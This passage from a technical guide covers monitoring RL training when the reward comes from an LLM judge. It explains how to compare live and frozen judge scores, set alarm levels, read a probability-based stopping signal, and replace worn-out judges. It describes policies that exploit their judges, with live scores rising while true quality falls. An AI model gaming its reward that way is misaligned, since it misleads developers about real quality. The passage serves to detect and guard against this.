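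| Flat | Flat | The policy has stopped improving, or both judges have reached their ceilings | Check for ceilings, and stop if there are none |

Human grading is most useful when the live score rises and the frozen score stays flat, because the result determines what the developer does next. If people find that the answers have improved, training can continue and the frozen judge needs replacing. If they find no improvement, the live judge needs repair. The developer should first check whether the frozen judge already gives most answers full marks, since that requires no human grading.

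Pausing training when the frozen judge's score falls does little harm, because the developer can resume from the same checkpoint if the frozen judge turns out to be wrong. If the fall is real, repairing the live judge and restarting from an earlier checkpoint is better, because in the experiments on repeated retraining of the judge, policies that had gone badly wrong were hard to recover even with a new judge.

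If both scores rise, the developer can leave human grading until the planned checkpoints but shouldn't skip it. In one of Zhou's mathematics runs, the live score and one frozen judge's score both rose by about 20 points while accuracy stayed the same.

### Why the frozen score's direction matters most

The developer wants to know whether more training will make the policy better. Suppose two runs changed as follows over their last 100 steps:

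| | Live score | Frozen score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | +1.0 | +0.3 | +0.7 |
| Run B | +0.1 | −0.3 | +0.4 |

Run B is the one to pause, even though the gap grew more in run A, because the frozen judge's scores are falling for B's answers and still rising for A's. The size of the gap also depends on how the two judges use their scales.

A small fall can be noise, so one simple rule is to stop after two falls in a row. *EvalStop* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this rule on simulated training runs. In 60% of the runs that used reinforcement learning, an outside quality score peaked partway through and then declined. In the rest, it rose until the end, apart from noise. With a check after every 15% of training, the rule stopped 99% of the declining runs and only 1.5% of the healthy ones. Stopping when the training loss (the quantity that the algorithm minimises) levelled off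 caught only 38% of the declining runs.

More noise made the two-fall rule worse. At the highest noise level Zhang and colleagues tried, it caught 70% of the declining runs and wrongly stopped 14% of the healthy ones. Checking every 5% of training saved about 24% of the planned computing, compared with less than 1% when checking every 30%.

The low false-alarm rate assumes that healthy runs keep improving, but many real runs level off. If the true score is flat and the noise is independent from one reading to the next, any three readings in a row have a one-in-six chance of being in descending order. Over 30 checks, the rule would stop more than 99% of such runs. Stopping a flat run does little harm, but the developer would be wrong to treat the stop as evidence of exploitation.

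### Setting an alarm level from earlier runs

An alarm based on the size of the fall is more reliable, and earlier runs can show how large a fall is normal. The developer takes several runs that used the same set-up and that people have reviewed and found healthy, and records the furthest the frozen score fell below its previous best in each run.

Suppose five healthy runs had largest falls of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 points. Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is 0.16. If such falls are roughly normally distributed, the level that a new healthy run has a 5% chance of exceeding is

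$$0.5 + 2.13 \times 0.16 \times \sqrt{1 + \tfrac{1}{5}} \approx 0.87.$$

The factor of 2.13 comes from the $t$ distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in a standard deviation estimated from only five runs. The square root allows for the uncertainty in their mean. Each run contributes its largest fall over all its checks, so the 5% applies to a whole run and needs no correction for repeated checking, provided the new run has the same number of checks. The same calculation works for the largest growth in the gap.

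Two earlier runs are too few to set the alarm reliably. It would have to be 7.7 standard deviations above their mean, compared with 2.3 for five runs, and the standard deviation would be a very rough estimate. The two identical 4-billion-parameter runs by Yang and colleagues differed by 3.1 points in their late external scores, but the difference was only 0.8 points between two runs of a variant that drops similar criteria together. A developer who had only the first pair could have set the alarm almost four times as far above the mean as one who had only the second.

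Alarm levels based on earlier runs also carry over any mistakes made in reviewing those runs. If all of those runs contained mild exploitation that reviewers missed, the developer will treat that much exploitation as normal.

Before acting on an alarm, the developer should re-score the stored answers to check that the frozen judge hasn't changed. Li tested a monitor on cases where a stricter judge made a product's quality appear to fall. When the monitor waited for the equivalent of 50 more items before attributing the fall to the product, it was wrong in 29 of 120 runs on assistant answers. Waiting for 300 items left more time to check the judge and reduced the number to 10. A developer who can pause training doesn't need to wait, because the frozen judge can re-score all the stored answers at once.

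### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

The live score is no use for deciding when to stop training. In all four main runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, it peaked at the last checkpoint or within one check of it. With the weak live judge, the panel's score had already peaked and started to fall by then.

Their alternative is the judge-free check from the same experiment, which they call the self-internalization gap. It is unrelated to the gap between judges. For each of 300 prompts $x$, the researchers sampled ten answers $y$ with the rubric $C$ in the policy's instructions, then compared how likely the same policy was to write each answer with and without the rubric:

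$$\Delta_t = \text{average of } \frac{\log \pi_t(y \mid x) - \log \pi_t(y \mid x, C)}{\text{number of tokens in } y}.$$

The result is normally negative, because the policy is more likely to write these answers when it can see the rubric. For example, if the average log-probability per token is −0.8 with the rubric and −1.2 without it, $\Delta_t$ is −0.4. If training is working, $\Delta_t$ rises towards zero, and the developer would stop training when it peaks.

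In the four main runs, $\Delta_t$ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score, and its correlation with that score was between 0.91 and 0.97. The correlations are less impressive than they sound, because any two curves that rise steeply and then level off will be strongly correlated. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. In the medical runs with the weak live judge, the peaks were:

| Policy size | Panel's score peaked | $\Delta_t$ peaked |
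|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | Step 250 | Step 250 |
| 14 billion | Step 200 | Step 200 |
| 32 billion | Step 400 | Step 325 |

The largest policy's run ended at step 400, so there was no reason to stop it early, but $\Delta_t$ would have stopped it 75 steps early. This mistake would have had little effect on the panel's score. Across the three runs, choosing the checkpoint where $\Delta_t$ peaked lost at most 0.13% of the panel's best score, while choosing by the live score lost between 0.45% and 1.81%. The panel's score was therefore nearly flat after its peak, and stopping would mainly have saved computing. Stopping matters much more in a run like Yang and colleagues' science run, where the external score fell by 22 points.

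If training damaged the policy's ability to follow a rubric it can see, $\Delta_t$ could be misleading, because it could rise when the answers written with the rubric got worse. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in the two weak-judge runs of the 7-billion-parameter policy. The panel's score for answers written with the rubric stayed between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science. Longer answers don't seem to explain the results either, since answers lengthened most under the weak judge, where $\Delta_t$ stalled or fell.

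A more serious limitation is that $\Delta_t$ doesn't test whether the rubric is sound. In the medical run with the strong live judge, $\Delta_t$ kept rising until the end, even though the panel preferred the untrained model's answers when it judged without the rubric. $\Delta_t$ also doesn't show which answers are faulty, and it requires a written rubric and access to the policy's probabilities. It is a useful addition to a frozen judge, particularly when judge calls are expensive, but it can't replace human grading.

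Other signals could work too. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used an automatic detector of reward hacking to decide when to stop training a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model. GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to one trained with a KL penalty, though its preference may not match people's. The researchers attribute the difference to the penalty, which limits how far the policy can improve.

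### How use wears out a frozen judge

Choosing checkpoints by their frozen judge scores selects for high scores, even though those scores never serve as reward. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their frozen scores have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard error of 0.1. The highest of 20 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.87, so the winner's score will be too high by about 0.19 on average. With five checkpoints it would be too high by 0.12, and with a hundred by 0.25.

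Using the same prompts for every checkpoint reduces this, because an easy set of prompts raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which checkpoint scores highest. If the checkpoints share half of the error variance, selection adds about 0.13. It adds less when one checkpoint really is much better than the others.

Scoring the winner again, using fresh answers to new prompts, corrects for this kind of luck. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, looked for a similar effect in 40 research proposals that a model had revised over six rounds using a judge's scores. Fresh scores were no lower on average than those given during revision, but the test was too small to rule out that the revision scores were modestly inflated.

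New prompts don't correct for a frozen judge's consistent preference for one kind of answer. Suppose a developer tries ten training settings that produce equally good policies, but the judge's systematic errors differ between them with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The winning setting will look about 0.46 points better than it is, and the same judge will repeat the error however many new prompts are used. The inflated frozen score also narrows the gap, which makes the run seem to have drifted less. If the developer makes many such choices over several projects, they end up optimizing for the frozen judge's scores even though the policy never trains on them.

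Random differences between runs add to the problem. Yang and colleagues tried leaving out five different shares of the medical criteria:

| Share of criteria left out | Late external score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 28.7 |
| 30% | 29.2 |
| 40% | 28.5 |
| 50% | 30.1 |
| 60% | 27.7 |

The best and worst scores differ by 2.4 points, less than the 3.1-point difference between two identical runs of the smaller policy. So leaving out half may not be best, and another run would probably score somewhat below 30.1. Yang and colleagues sensibly recommend a range of 30 to 50%.

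A developer can protect against this with a second frozen judge that isn't used for any decision during development. This reserve judge should come from a different model family and use its own set of prompts. At the end, it scores the starting policy and the chosen checkpoint once. If the improvement is 1.2 points under the regular frozen judge but 0.4 under the reserve judge on a comparable scale, the developer shouldn't report 1.2. If the difference matters, people should grade the answers.

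The reserve judge stops being independent once the developer uses its result to make another choice. For example, if a developer rejects a checkpoint because of the reserve judge's score and then tries others until one passes, the developer is selecting on that judge too and needs a new one for the final estimate. Even an unused reserve judge can share errors with the live judge, so the developer still needs human grading after a good result.

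### Replacing a frozen judge

A frozen judge needs replacing when the policy becomes too capable for it to grade reliably, when its scores reach a ceiling, when its provider withdraws it, or when too many decisions have depended on it. A newer or larger model isn't always better. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) compares Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. Only the 4-billion-parameter judge was clearly better than the next smaller one. The developer should therefore test candidate judges against human grades of recent answers.

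The old and new judges then score the same saved answers from several checkpoints, including early and late ones. Their scales will usually differ. Let $m_{\text{old}}$ and $m_{\text{new}}$ be the two judges' mean scores on these answers, and $\sigma_{\text{old}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{new}}$ the standard deviations. An old score $x$ corresponds to

$$m_{\text{new}} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{new}}}{\sigma_{\text{old}}}\,(x - m_{\text{old}}).$$

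If the old judge's scores have a mean of 5.0 and a standard deviation of 1.2, and the new judge's have a mean of 6.0 and a standard deviation of 1.8, an old score of 5.2 corresponds to a new score of 6.3.

The developer should report both judges' scores over the whole overlap rather than join them into one line. If the old judge's scores fell between steps 400 and 600 while the new judge's rose, a single line would hide the disagreement. If the developer still has all the answers, the new judge can score every checkpoint, and the conversion is needed only to compare with older results. The developer also needs to set a new baseline and new alarm levels for the gap.

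Educational testing has long used similar methods. Score equating puts results from different versions of an exam on one scale, often by including some of the same questions in each. In trend scoring, graders mark answers from an earlier year alongside the current ones to check that their standards haven't changed. Sunkavalli applies this principle to language-model judges and advises against mixing scores from different versions of a judge without equating them again.

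Equating works when two exams measure the same thing and differ mainly in difficulty. Two judges may disagree about which answers are better, and no conversion of the old scores can fix that. Zhang and Yang measured this disagreement by having pairs of older and newer judges from three model families score the same research proposals. The table shows how much the top 30% of proposals changed when the newer judge replaced the older one. The last column shows that change minus the average change between two runs of the same judge.

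| Change of judge | Mean score, in standard deviations | Top 30% that changed | Beyond repeat-run noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% | 12 points |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (possibly noise) | 39% | 35 points |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% | 14 points |

Gemma's mean score hardly changed, but its selection of proposals changed the most after accounting for noise. For Qwen and Gemma, a straight-line conversion explained less than 8% of the variation in score changes across individual proposals. The new Mistral judge gave 93% of the proposals the same score, which left almost no variation to convert.

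Zhang and Yang recommend a check of about 200 judge calls before replacing a judge. If the new judge gives most answers the same score, the developer shouldn't use it. If it changes the ranking by more than a repeat run would, the developer should re-score the old answers with the new judge. Converting scores between the two judges' scales is enough only when the overall score level has changed but the ranking hasn't. Zhang and Yang set the thresholds for these decisions after seeing some of the data, so the thresholds need testing on other data. In a later test with GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, converting the scores reduced disagreements about which proposals passed a cut-off from 33% to 19%.

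The comparison with exams also fails because a policy's answers change in response to the judges, so a conversion based on early checkpoints may not work for later ones. Gemma 4 scored weak proposals 0.80 standard deviations lower than Gemma 3 did, but scored strong ones 0.43 higher. If a policy improved from weak answers to strong ones, a correction based on the early answers would add 0.80 to the new judge's scores when it should subtract 0.43. The error of 1.23 standard deviations would look like a large improvement in the policy. The developer therefore needs to keep the old judge running for a while after the change, if it is still available, and repeat the comparison on new checkpoints.
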